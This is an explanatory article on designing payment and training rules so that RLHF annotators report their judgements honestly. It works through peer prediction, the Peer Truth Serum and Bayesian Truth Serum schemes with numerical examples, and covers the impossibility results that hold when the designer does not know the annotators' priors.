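# Keeping annotator feedback honest when the annotators' beliefs are unknown: incentive-compatible training of reward models

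## How does a reward model learn from annotators, and why might they not answer honestly?

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It then writes fluently, but it also reproduces what was in the text, including abuse and falsehoods. In the second stage, developers train the model to give responses that people judge to be better, and the dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, annotators, who may be people or other language models, compare responses. A separate reward model learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score, and the developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

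A reward model learns from annotators' answers, but nobody can directly check whether those answers match what the annotators think. Researchers working on incentive-compatible feedback study how a designer, the person who sets the questions, payments and training rule, can make honesty the annotator's best choice. The problem is hardest when the designer does not know what the annotators believe about one another.

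### From comparisons to scores

The philosopher Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the method into four steps. Annotators first rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several annotators judged the same output, the designer combines their answers. The designer then fits the reward model to the result, and finally uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this last step as usually "KL-regularized", meaning that the language model is trained to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they depend just as much on those comparisons being honest.

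The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the chance that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the score difference, so only the difference matters. Scores of 2 and 1 give A a 73% chance, and so do scores of 12 and 11. A's chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 95% when A's score is 3 higher.

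*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives the formula by modelling a single judgement. The annotator has a score in mind for each response, random noise from a Gumbel distribution shifts each score at the moment of judging, and the annotator picks the response whose shifted score is higher. The difference between the two noise terms follows a logistic distribution, which yields the formula. An honest annotator who scores A higher than B by 1 will therefore still choose B about 27% of the time, and two honest annotators will often disagree, so disagreement alone is not evidence of lying.

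The designer chooses the scores that make the observed labels most probable. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, each label for A adds a penalty of 0.31 (minus the logarithm of 0.73) and each label for B adds 1.31. Fitting adjusts the scores until the total penalty over all the labels is as small as possible. If 73% of many labels favour A, the gap between the two scores settles at 1.

That procedure assumes that every label is an honest draw. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the assumption explicitly as a true probability that the population prefers A, with each label a random draw with that probability. They say the field has relied on this assumption mostly without noticing. In their own model, the annotator draws from the true probability only on the comparisons they pay attention to, and otherwise picks A or B with equal probability.

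The effect of bad labels depends on how they are bad. Suppose the true gap is 1 and annotators flip a coin on 40% of comparisons. A then wins 0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 64% of the time, and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.57. The reward model still ranks A first but underestimates how much better it is. Suppose instead that the 40% come from annotators who always choose B. A then wins only 44% of the time, the fitted gap is −0.25, and the reward model ranks the worse response first. More labels from the same mixture would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true gap.

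It is harder to estimate how common bad labels are. Liu and colleagues cite work that puts noise above 20% in many preference datasets, but they also stress that a preference has no true label, so some of that "noise" may be honest disagreement. The overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a statistical repair that gives each annotator a reliability parameter, which scales the gap between the two responses' scores. At zero, the annotator's choices are random, and at high values the annotator almost always picks the better response. A designer can use this parameter to discount careless annotators after collecting their labels, but it gives them no reason to take more care. A single number per annotator will also miss someone who is reliable on most topics but slants their answers on one.

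### Three reasons for a dishonest label

The most common reason is to save effort. Suppose a designer pays a flat ten cents per label, and reading carefully takes effort that an annotator values at three cents. The annotator gains seven cents by reading carefully but ten by clicking at random. The designer can see the labels but not the effort behind them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Under the standard theory, described in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018), the designer should pay more for results that are more likely under high effort than under low effort. To do this, the designer must already know how likely each result is in both cases.

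A second reason to misreport is to earn more under the payment rule. An annotator might read both responses carefully and prefer B, but expect most colleagues to choose A. If the designer pays a bonus for agreement, that annotator expects to earn more by choosing A. Unlike the random clicker, this annotator has formed a preference and hides it. In practice the two reasons mix. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes work by Jason Hartline and colleagues on students who graded one another's assignments. The scoring rule rewarded accurate grades, but a student could score 96% for accuracy by giving every assignment 80%, without telling good work from bad.

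Finally, annotators may answer dishonestly to steer the model. They may want the finished system to favour a political party, a brand or a moral view, and may accept lower pay to make that happen.

These reasons call for different remedies. Payment rules can address the first two: the designer can make careful reading worthwhile, and can remove the temptation to report a more profitable answer by fixing the rule that creates it. Against steering, a payment works only if it exceeds what the annotator would give up to influence the model, which the designer rarely knows. A more direct remedy is a training rule under which a slanted answer cannot move the result in the annotator's favour. Such a rule does little about boredom, because an annotator who does not care about the model loses nothing by answering at random.

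Ordinary users of chat products now supply comparisons too, but they have no contract under which a designer could pay them a bonus. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing them responses from two models, one known to be stronger, and filtering or weighting each user's labels based on how that user chooses between the two. This method sorts users but doesn't give them a reason to try harder, and a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style may look careless.

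### Honest about what?

So far "honest" has meant reporting what one thinks. That leaves open which question the annotator is answering, and Coyne distinguishes three possibilities.

Under *extension*, annotators stand in for the designers and should answer as they would. OpenAI's researchers said openly that they were aligning InstructGPT, a 2022 model, to their own preferences, and they applied a soft cut-off to candidate annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under *evidence*, annotators know something the designers do not, either a fact or what a community thinks. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant here, because the researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Under *authority*, annotators decide. Coyne compares a representative group of annotators to a small legislature,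 whose verdicts give the designer a reason to act because of who its members are.

Suppose an annotator must mark a response as harmful or not harmful. A user asked for the lyrics of a popular song, and the response prints them in full, including a slur. The annotator knows that company policy bars slurs, has seen the slur hurt people, believes most people accept it in a lyric, and would let the system print it.

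| Reading of the task | Question the annotator answers | Honest label |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Would the designer call this harmful? | Harmful |
| Evidence about a fact | Does this hurt people? | Harmful |
| Evidence about the community | Would most people object? | Not harmful |
| Authority | Should the system be barred from this? | Not harmful |

The label "harmful" is therefore honest under only two of the four readings, even though the annotator's beliefs are the same under all four.

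Which checks make sense depends on the role annotators are meant to play. A golden question, one whose answer the designer already knows, tests for extension. If annotators are meant to exercise authority, the same test pushes them to match the designer's answer instead of giving their own. Coyne argues that measures of agreement between annotators suit extension and questions of fact, but not cases where the aim is to record a divided public's views. Many instructions don't make the role clear. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this could mean according to company policy, community standards or the annotator's own view. He suspects that such vagueness partly explains the low agreement rates in the field. Even a perfect payment rule couldn't fix this, because annotators would be honestly answering different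 questions and their answers would be recorded as if they were about the same one. The rule would also need annotators to have an answer to report, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often have no settled preference.

### The vocabulary of incentives

Suppose the reading is settled, and two annotators, Ana and Ben, compare the same two responses.

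Ana's *signal* is her private conclusion, and her *report* is what she submits. If she concludes that B is better but submits A, her signal is B and her report is A.

A *prior* is a probability distribution over everyone's signals, held before anyone has seen the responses. Ana might give a 40% chance that her signal and Ben's will both favour A, a 30% chance that both will favour B, and a 15% chance to each of the two ways they could split. If her own signal then turns out to be A, she updates the chance that Ben's is also A to 40/55, or 73%. If hers is B, she updates the chance that his is also B to 30/45, or 67%.

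They have a *common prior* if Ben starts from the same four numbers. They may still disagree after reading, but only because they received different signals.

A scheme is *incentive-compatible* if an honest report is an annotator's best choice. The flat fee of ten cents is not, since clicking at random nets three cents more than reading. To change this, the designer can make one comparison in ten a golden question, indistinguishable from the rest, and add a dollar for each golden question answered correctly. If a careful reader gets 90% of them right and a random clicker 50%, the bonus adds an average of nine cents a label for the reader and five for the clicker. Reading then nets sixteen cents and clicking fifteen, so an honest report is the better choice by one cent.

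Incentive compatibility comes in two strengths. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* if it is never worse for an annotator than any alternative, whatever the other annotators do. Suppose three annotators vote on which of two responses the developer keeps, and each cares only about the outcome. The vote of one annotator, Ana, matters only when the other two split, and then an honest vote gets her the response she prefers, so she doesn't need to predict how they will vote.

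Honesty is a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* if each annotator, given their beliefs, does best by being honest when the others are honest. Suppose the designer pays Ana and Ben a dollar each when their reports match. If Ana's signal is A and she expects Ben to be honest, she earns 73 cents on average by reporting A and 27 by reporting B. If her signal is B, she earns 67 cents on average by reporting B and 33 by reporting A. The same holds for Ben, so honesty is an equilibrium. It is not a dominant strategy, because if Ben always reported A, Ana would do best to report A even when her signal is B.

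Every scheme in which honesty is dominant also has an honest equilibrium, but the reverse does not hold. When a scheme has an honest equilibrium but honesty is not dominant, an annotator's best answer depends on their beliefs about the other annotators.

### What the designer has to know

The equilibrium in the last example depended on the four numbers in the prior. A designer can be in one of three positions regarding such numbers.

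If the designer knows the prior, they have the 73% and the 67% before anyone starts work, so they can set the payments and confirm that honest answers earn more by then.

If Ana and Ben instead share a prior that the designer does not know, the designer cannot compute the right payments beforehand. But a given signal still changes both annotators' expectations in the same way, and a scheme might exploit that, for instance by asking for forecasts or by estimating the pattern from many answers.

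In the third case, the annotators' priors differ. Ana keeps her numbers, but Ben starts out believing there is a 70% chance that both will favour A, a 6% chance that both will favour B, and a 12% chance of each kind of split. If Ben's signal is B, he thinks there is only a 6/18, or 33%, chance that Ana has the same signal. Under the dollar-for-a-match rule, he does better to report A, while Ana, if she has the same signal and expects Ben to be honest, does better to report B.

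Economists faced this difficulty long before reward models existed, and Carroll gives an example. A seller has one object and two buyers. Half the time both buyers value it at the same amount, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The other half of the time their values are independent, and neither buyer knows which case holds. The seller asks for their values, sells to the higher bidder at the reported price, and adds a side bet. Each buyer receives 1 from the seller if the two reports are identical and pays 1 if they differ. An honest buyer breaks even on the purchase and, on average, on the bet. A liar's report has no chance of matching the other buyer's honest one, so the liar loses 1 on the bet, which is more than they could gain by buying the object at a lower price. The seller therefore receives the full value of the sale.

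The scheme can fail if one number changes. If the buyers think the shared-value case arises 40% of the time, an honest buyer expects to lose 0.2 on the bet and stays away. A buyer who has found out that the values are independent expects to lose 1. Carroll notes that the economists who proved such results meant them as commentary on modelling, not as schemes to use in practice, but a bonus for matching labels is the same kind of bet with lower stakes.

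Small errors can do similar damage. In another of Carroll's cases, a buyer and a seller both observe the quality of a good, the buyer reports it, and the seller may challenge a false report and have the buyer fined. This works if both are certain of what they saw and that the other saw the same. But if each has a small chance of misperceiving the quality, a seller who hears an unexpected report can't tell which of them is mistaken. The seller then hesitates to challenge, so the buyer loses the reason to report honestly. Annotators who judge long technical responses misperceive quality far more often than that.

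These schemes all rely on *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows the probabilities, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Strategic Analysis of Auctions*, the economist Wilson (2020) concluded from decades of work on real auctions that a design has to withstand variations and "cannot depend on the common knowledge assumed in exploratory analyses", which can only indicate what participants' incentives might be. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, had already formalized the complaint that the theory assumes too much common knowledge among the players and the planner. They studied mechanisms that must work across a much wider range of beliefs the players might hold.

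The assumption is harder to justify for annotation than for most auctions, because annotators come and go, often never meet, and may be language models from different developers. *Aggregation* notes that paying annotators by comparing their reports with those of others requires either a common prior or enough data to estimate how the reports relate, and that a small annotation job may have neither.

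## Why does the best report depend on what an annotator believes about the others?

Paying Ana and Ben a dollar for matching reports kept them honest because each thought the other had probably reached the same conclusion, whatever that conclusion was. An annotator who reaches an unexpected conclusion often thinks the others probably disagree. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose response A comes from a model that usually writes the better answer. Before reading the responses, every annotator believes A is better with probability 0.9. Each annotator judges independently and identifies the better response 80% of the time.

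Ana and Ben both find A better with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.58. They both find B better with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.10. In the remaining 0.32 they split, half of it each way. Either of them alone therefore finds A better with probability 0.74 and B better with probability 0.26, and Ana can work out what to expect from Ben:

| Ana's signal | Chance that Ben's signal is A | Chance that Ben's signal is B |
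|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58/0.74 = 0.784 | 0.216 |
| B | 0.16/0.26 = 0.615 | 0.385 |

If Ana finds B better, her estimate of the chance that Ben does too rises from 0.26 to 0.385, but she still thinks he is more likely to say A. Under the dollar-for-a-match rule, she expects 62 cents for saying A and 38 cents for truthfully saying B, so she says A. Ben reasons the same way, and the designer receives A on every comparison, including those where B was better. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes such schemes as guessing games in disguise. In its example, someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a picture will label it "lynx", because few others will know the species.

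Ana's reasoning is sound. She knows she makes mistakes, and even after finding B better, she gives A a 69% chance (0.18/0.26) of being truly better. But the designer already knew that A was the favourite. The designer lacks the evidence from Ana's reading, and the dollar gives her an incentive to withhold it.

### From a report to a forecast

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed the peer-prediction method, which pays an annotator for the forecast her report implies instead of for agreement. Ana submits only her signal. The designer, who knows the prior, looks up the matching row of the table above and treats it as Ana's forecast of Ben's report. Once Ben has reported, the designer scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule, a payment that is highest on average when the forecast matches what the forecaster believes.

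Under the simplest such rule, the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to Ben's report. Suppose Ana's signal is B. If she reports B, the designer scores her on the second row, and her expected score is 0.615 × ln 0.615 + 0.385 × ln 0.385 = −0.67. If she reports A, the designer scores her on the first row, and her expected score is 0.615 × ln 0.784 + 0.385 × ln 0.216 = −0.74, so she does better by reporting honestly. The same is true when her signal is A, where she expects −0.52 if she reports A and −0.59 if she reports B.

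This differs from a bonus for agreement. When Ana reports B, she scores −0.96 if Ben also says B and −0.49 if he says A, so she does better when they disagree. Her report implies a probability for each of Ben's possible answers, and a report of B still implies that he will probably say A.

Scores can be negative, but Miller and colleagues point out that the designer can add a constant to every payment so that annotators are willing to take part, and multiply all payments by a constant so that reading is worth the effort. Neither change affects which report is best. Miller and colleagues also show how to balance the budget by having each annotator fund the payment of someone whose score she cannot influence.

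The method works only if different signals lead to different forecasts, a condition called *stochastic relevance*. Ana must also believe that Ben will be honest, and the designer's table must match her beliefs. The paper acknowledges that an annotator whose beliefs differ from the designer's may misreport so that the designer scores her on a forecast closer to her own. It suggests letting annotators state their prior beliefs separately, ideally before they see what they are judging.

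### Paying more for the rarer answer

Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, arrive at a simpler payment. The designer keeps a public tally of past reports. An annotator whose report matches a peer's earns a constant divided by that answer's share of the tally, and one whose report does not match earns nothing. If the tally agrees with the prior, A's share is 0.74 and B's is 0.26. With the constant set to 1, a match on A pays 1/0.74 = 1.35 and a match on B pays 1/0.26 = 3.85. Ana's expected payments are then:

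| Ana's signal | She says A | She says B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.06 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.83 | 1.48 |

Honesty is best in both rows. The higher payment for B makes up for the lower chance of a match. When there are only two answers, the rule is simple enough for an annotator to remember. They report the answer they think is more common than the tally suggests.

An annotator who skips the reading expects exactly 1 from either answer, because the chance of a match and the size of the payment cancel out. A careful reader expects 0.74 × 1.06 + 0.26 × 1.48 = 1.17. If reading takes effort worth three cents to an annotator, as in the earlier example, the constant must be at least about 18 cents to make reading worthwhile. The designer can then deduct 18 cents from every payment, so that an annotator who skips the reading earns nothing on average.

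These calculations assume that annotators care only about their average earnings. An honest report of B pays 3.85 with a 38% chance, while a false report of A pays 1.35 with a 62% chance, and a sufficiently cautious annotator would choose the false report. Miller and colleagues suggest paying in tickets for a lottery with a fixed prize, or averaging the score over several peers to reduce the effect of chance.

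The Peer Truth Serum makes weaker assumptions about annotators' beliefs than the original method does. Miller and colleagues needed everyone with the same signal to make the same forecast, since otherwise the designer could not look it up. Faltings and colleagues say they know of no setting where that is reasonable. They keep the common prior but let each annotator update it privately, subject to one condition, called *self-predicting*: the update must multiply the probability of the answer the annotator observes by a larger factor than that of any other answer. When Ana finds B better, she multiplies the chance that Ben says B by 1.48 and the chance that he says A by 0.83. These factors are her expected payments in the second row, so under this condition her honest report has the highest expected payment. With two answers, the condition holds whenever finding an answer better makes an annotator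 think it more likely that a peer will too.

That can fail when an annotator learns two things at once. Suppose Ana finds B more accurate but also notices that A is longer and better formatted, and she has seen colleagues swayed by formatting before. She may then favour B herself while thinking Ben *less* likely to choose it than she did before. Miller and colleagues discuss a problem of this kind, using an economic model of "yes men" who know both what they think and what the boss will think. No scoring rule can extract only what the yes men themselves think. Miller and colleagues' remedy is to ask about each quality separately, so that nothing the annotator leaves out helps to predict a peer's report.

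The tally also has to be close to the prior. In the example, honesty is best as long as A's share of the tally is between 0.615 and 0.784, the two forecasts in the first table. Outside that range, an annotator who gets one of the two signals does better by misreporting it.

### The same payments in a different pool

Now suppose the designer keeps paying 1.35 for a match on A and 3.85 for a match on B, but the weaker model improves until it is as good as the other. Annotators then start from a 50/50 prior and are still right 80% of the time. An annotator who finds A better expects a peer to agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

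That annotator earns 0.68 × 1.35 = 0.92 on average by saying A and 0.32 × 3.85 = 1.23 by saying B, so the false report pays a third more. An annotator who finds B better also does best to say B, which earns 2.62 on average, compared with 0.43 for saying A. If the others are honest, therefore, each annotator earns the most by reporting B regardless of which response they find better, and the designer learns nothing from the labels.

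Paying a plain dollar for a match would have worked in this pool, since an annotator expects 68 cents for honesty and 32 for lying. That rule failed in the first pool, and the rule that repaired the first pool encourages lying in this one. Only the annotators' expectations of one another have changed, not their skill or character. Logarithmic payments also fail if the designer keeps using the old table. An annotator with signal A expects a peer to say A with probability 0.68, but the designer will credit her with a prediction of 0.784 if she reports A or 0.615 if she reports B. Since 0.615 is closer to her belief, she does better by reporting B, with an expected payment of −0.64 instead of −0.66.

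Faltings and colleagues designed their rule with some protection against this, because each new report changes the tally. Suppose it holds 1,000 reports, 740 of them for A. If every new annotator says B, A's share falls below 0.68 after 89 more reports, and from then on an honest report of A can pay again. Faltings and colleagues call such misreports *helpful* because each one moves the tally towards what annotators believe. They prove that the tally converges on the true frequencies if annotators are "informed", meaning their shared prior lies on the same side of the tally as the truth does.

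That guarantee is useful for an opinion poll, where the tally is the product, but much less useful for a reward model. About half of those 89 reports came from annotators who had found A better, and the false labels stay attached to particular responses in the training data after the tally has recovered. The designer would have to notice the shift and discard them.

### Why no payment rule fits every pool

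A cleverer formula would not have solved the problem. Suppose there is a third pool, in which annotators believe beforehand that A is truly better with probability 0.36 and are again right 80% of the time. Carla, an annotator in this pool, finds A better. She now gives A a 69% chance (0.288/0.416) of being truly better, the same chance Ana gives it after finding B better in the first pool. Carla and Ana therefore hold the same beliefs about every other annotator, and each expects any given peer to say A with probability 0.615.

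A designer who sees only the reports, and does not know which pool they come from, must offer Ana and Carla the same payments. Since Ana and Carla also hold the same beliefs about every peer, the same report is best for both of them, and using more peers would not help. Ana lies if that report is A, and Carla lies if it is B. Faltings and colleagues make this argument in general terms, showing that two different priors, updated on two different observations, can give the same posterior.

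Radanovic and Faltings (2013) prove the general result in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*. In their setting, annotators share a prior and update it in the same way, the designer does not know the prior, and annotators report only their signal. If the designer places no restriction on how annotators update, no payment scheme makes honesty a Bayes-Nash equilibrium for all the beliefs they might hold. This remains true even if the designer can assume that a peer is most likely to see a given answer when the annotator has seen it too. Ana's and Carla's pools both satisfy that assumption.

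The theorem leaves several options open, each with a drawback. Radanovic and Faltings show that a plain bonus for agreement keeps reports honest if every annotator thinks her own signal is also the most likely signal for a peer. If annotators are right 80% of the time, this condition holds for any prior between 0.2 and 0.8, and the designer doesn't need to know the prior. The condition fails for comparisons with a more lopsided prior, where a surprising honest answer would be most useful.

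A designer can also settle for covering a limited range of priors. For example, paying about 1.54 for a match on A and 2.86 for a match on B, as if A's share were 0.65, keeps annotators honest in both the 0.9 pool and the 50/50 pool, though not in Carla's. Or the designer can ask annotators for more than a signal, such as a forecast of what others will say. But Radanovic and Faltings show that, with three or more possible answers and no restriction on beliefs, no scheme that scores the signal and the forecast separately can guarantee honesty.

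Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, ask which *information structures*, meaning common priors over all annotators' signals, permit honest elicitation at all. Their answer is a version of stochastic relevance. For each annotator, any two different signals must lead to different beliefs about the signals of all the others taken together. If two signals lead to the same beliefs, each possible report has the same expected payment after either signal, so no scheme can make the annotator strictly prefer the right report after both, even if the designer knows the prior.

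Zhang and Chen show that if the condition holds and the designer knows the prior, the designer can always make honesty each annotator's strictly best reply when the others are honest. Their scheme extends that of Miller and colleagues by scoring each annotator on the forecast her report implies for everyone else's reports jointly, instead of for one peer's report. This helps when no single peer's report is informative but the combination is. They also give a version for a designer who does not know the prior. It requires a slightly stronger condition and at least three annotators, who must report forecasts as well as signals.

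They consider stochastic relevance a weak requirement that most real situations probably meet. That seems right, but rewarding honesty is expensive when the requirement is only barely met. Suppose annotators believe A is better with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9. Ana's chance that Ben says B is then 0.223 if her own signal is B and 0.201 if it is A. The two forecasts differ, so honesty can be rewarded, but a careful reader now expects only 1.02 from the Peer Truth Serum, while a clicker expects 1. To cover three cents of effort, the constant would have to rise from 18 cents to about $1.38. At a prior of 1, Ana would attribute any signal of B to her own mistake, and no payment based on Ben's report could motivate her to report it honestly.

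### When everyone gives the same answer

All these rules share a weakness with paying a dollar for a match. If Ben always says A, Ana does best to say A too, and vice versa. Everyone saying A is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everyone saying B. Theorists call such equilibria *uninformative* because the reports don't depend on the signals.

They would matter less if they paid badly. In the 0.9 pool, with each rule fitted to the right prior, the average payments per report are:

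| Rule | Everyone is honest | Everyone says A | Everyone says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar for a match | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Peer Truth Serum | 1.17 | 1.35 | 3.85 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.56 | −0.24 | −0.96 |

Honest annotators sometimes disagree, which costs them money under the first two rules, while annotators who all give the same report always match. Under the Peer Truth Serum, the larger payment that made an honest B worthwhile also means that a unanimous B pays more than three times as much as honesty, at least until the tally reflects those reports. The logarithmic score penalizes a unanimous B but not a unanimous A. Annotators in these equilibria also save the effort of reading, which the table doesn't include.

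*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium of peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, in a scheme that collects forecasts as well as signals, annotators who all name the same answer earn the most the scheme can pay if effort is no burden to them.

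Annotators can all end up giving the same report without conspiring. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) models people who form a graded impression but must give one of two reports, so each uses a cut-off to choose between them. Suppose a few annotators say A in borderline cases because A is the more common report. A then becomes even more common, so it now pays to say A in cases that lean slightly towards B, and the cut-off keeps moving. The paper finds that when annotators are paid for agreement, the uninformative equilibria are stable, provided that an annotator with an extreme impression expects almost everyone else's to be less extreme. A cut-off in the middle generally lasts only if an annotator right at it expects exactly the same pay from either report, although some patterns of impressions allow a stable one.

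Miller and colleagues propose drawing each annotator's peer at random after the reports are in, and looking for suspicious patterns. The random draw makes a private deal between two annotators harder, but it doesn't help when everybody gives the same answer. They also observe that if the budget is balanced, the whole group cannot gain by colluding, since every payment to one annotator is taken from another. But then a group of honest annotators also earns nothing overall for the effort of reading, and a group that always answers A earns the same without reading.

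Other schemes remove the profit but leave the equilibrium in place. One, analysed in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022), pays annotators for matching a peer's report on the current comparison and deducts the same amount for matching the peer's report on the previous one. Annotators who always say A match both times and earn zero. Honest annotators in the 0.9 pool match 68% of the time on the same comparison and 61.5% across different ones, so they earn an average of 6.5 cents per comparison if a match pays a dollar. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), uninformative reports likewise earn nothing for anyone but the first participant. Annotators still do better by earning zero without reading if the effort of reading outweighs what honesty earns. Deducting for matches across comparisons also doesn't deter annotators who all choose the longer response,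 because their reports agree on each comparison but vary from one to the next.

If the designer knows the prior, there are two possible signals, and annotators are in symmetric positions, honesty can be made to pay more than every other equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope* shows how to do this by choosing the scoring rule and slightly modifying the scheme. A designer who doesn't know the prior can't do this. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, consider annotators who all read carefully and then all swap the labels, reporting A for B and B for A. In a pool where A is the favourite, their reports look exactly like honest reports from a mirror-image pool where B is the favourite. If honesty paid strictly more than swapping in one pool, swapping would pay strictly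 more than honesty in the other. Kong and Schoenebeck think such a swap is unlikely in practice because it takes extreme coordination. They construct a scheme in which honesty pays as much as any relabelling and more than every other equilibrium in which all annotators use the same strategy.

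## Can honesty be rewarded when the designer does not know the prior?

Miller and colleagues suggested that a designer could estimate the prior from past reports. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that this works only if the past reports were honest. If annotators gave them honestly without a payment rule, the designer doesn't need one now, and if they didn't, the estimated prior will be wrong.

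The example of Ana and Carla shows what other information might help. When Ana finds B better in the 0.9 pool and Carla finds A better in hers, they hold the same beliefs about their peers, so no payment based only on reports about that comparison can keep both of them honest. But before reading, Ana expected a peer to say A with probability 0.74, while Carla put that probability at 0.416. Over many comparisons, honest annotators in the two pools would say A at those respective rates. A designer can detect this difference by asking annotators for forecasts or by looking at their reports on many comparisons at once.

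### Answers that are more common than people predicted

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) asks each annotator for a signal and for a forecast of how the other annotators' reports will divide. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, restate its scoring formula. In a large group, an annotator who reports answer k scores

ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(y_j / x_j).

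Here x_j is the share of the others who report answer j, y_j is the annotator's own forecast of that share, and ȳ_j is the geometric mean of the others' forecasts. The first term is positive if the annotator's answer is more common than the others predicted. The second term rewards an accurate forecast. It is zero when the forecast matches the actual shares and negative otherwise.

In the 0.9 pool, where annotators are right 80% of the time, those who find A better forecast that 78.4% will say A, and those who find B better forecast 61.5%. If the group is large and honest, the first term comes to:

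| Truly better response | Share saying A | Mean forecast for A | Score for saying A | Score for saying B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 74.7% | +0.07 | −0.19 |
| B | 20% | 64.6% | −1.17 | +0.85 |

Suppose Ana finds B better. She still gives A a 69% chance of being truly better, but her expected payoff is 0.13 for saying B and −0.31 for saying A. If she finds A better, her expected payoff is 0.04 for saying A and −0.17 for saying B. In both cases she expects more from answering honestly, without the designer having supplied a prior.

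The calculation relies on the shares settling near 80% and 20%, which takes many annotators. In the version for finite groups, Prelec adds one imaginary report for each answer, so that no share is zero, and leaves out the reports of the annotator being scored and of one peer at a time. With three annotators, that leaves one real report, so A's share can only be one third or two thirds. An annotator who finds A better thinks the remaining annotator probably forecast 78.4%. Even if that annotator also reported A, A's share would be only two thirds, which is below the forecast. The first term then averages −0.26 per peer for honestly reporting A and +0.46 for falsely reporting B.

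Witkowski and Parkes give a similar example with three annotators, and point out that the number needed to reward honesty depends on the prior, which the designer doesn't know. If annotators are right 80% of the time, honesty is first rewarded with four annotators per comparison if the prior is 0.5, twelve if it is 0.9, and more than sixty if it is 0.99. The formula also puts no limit on how much an annotator can lose, since a forecast of zero for an answer that somebody gives scores minus infinity.

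### Borrowing one forecast

Witkowski and Parkes's *robust* version works with any group of three or more annotators. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third annotator, Dan, each report a signal and a forecast. The designer scores Ana's forecast against Dan's reported signal with a proper scoring rule, which rewards her for forecasting honestly. To score Ana's signal, the designer needs to turn it into a forecast, as Miller and colleagues did, but has no prior to calculate one from, so the designer adjusts Ben's forecast instead.

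Suppose Ben forecasts a 0.6 probability that Dan will say A, which is 0.4 from the nearer end of the scale, 1. If Ana reports A, the designer raises Ben's forecast by 0.4 to 1, and if she reports B, the designer lowers it by 0.4 to 0.2. The designer then applies the quadratic rule, which pays 2q − q² for a forecast q if Dan says A and 1 − q² if he says B.

| Ana's report | Adjusted forecast | Payment if Dan says A | Payment if Dan says B |
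|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

If Ana believes Dan will say A with probability p, her expected score is p if she reports A and 0.36p + 0.96(1 − p), or 0.96 − 0.6p, if she reports B. Reporting A therefore gives her a higher expected score exactly when p exceeds 0.6, which is Ben's forecast. The threshold equals Ben's forecast whatever forecast he gives, because his forecast is halfway between the two adjusted ones and the quadratic rule gives the higher expected score to whichever is closer to p. Under that rule, submitting q when one believes p lowers the expected score by (p − q)². Under the logarithmic rule, the closer forecast doesn't always have the higher expected score.

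Ana is therefore honest if her belief about Dan is above Ben's forecast when she finds A better, and below it when she finds B better. This is where the common prior enters. If she shares Ben's prior, she knows that a forecast of 0.784 means his signal was A and that 0.615 means it was B. Taking his signal into account along with her own, she believes that Dan will say A with these probabilities:

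| Ben's signal | Ben's forecast | Ana's belief if she finds A better | Ana's belief if she finds B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.784 | 0.796 | 0.740 |
| B | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.416 |

In both rows, Ben's forecast lies between Ana's two possible beliefs. A common prior guarantees this, because her belief is his forecast updated on one more signal. Ana doesn't see Ben's forecast before she reports, but honesty is her best choice in either row. If she finds B better, she earns an average of 0.76 from the adjusted forecast for saying B and 0.62 for saying A. If she finds A better, she earns an average of 0.78 for saying A and 0.73 for saying B.

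Now suppose Ben started from a 50/50 prior and Ana knows it. He will forecast 0.68 if he finds A better and 0.32 if he finds B better. Ana's beliefs haven't changed, but all of them are now above the forecast Ben would give, so she does best to report A whatever she finds.

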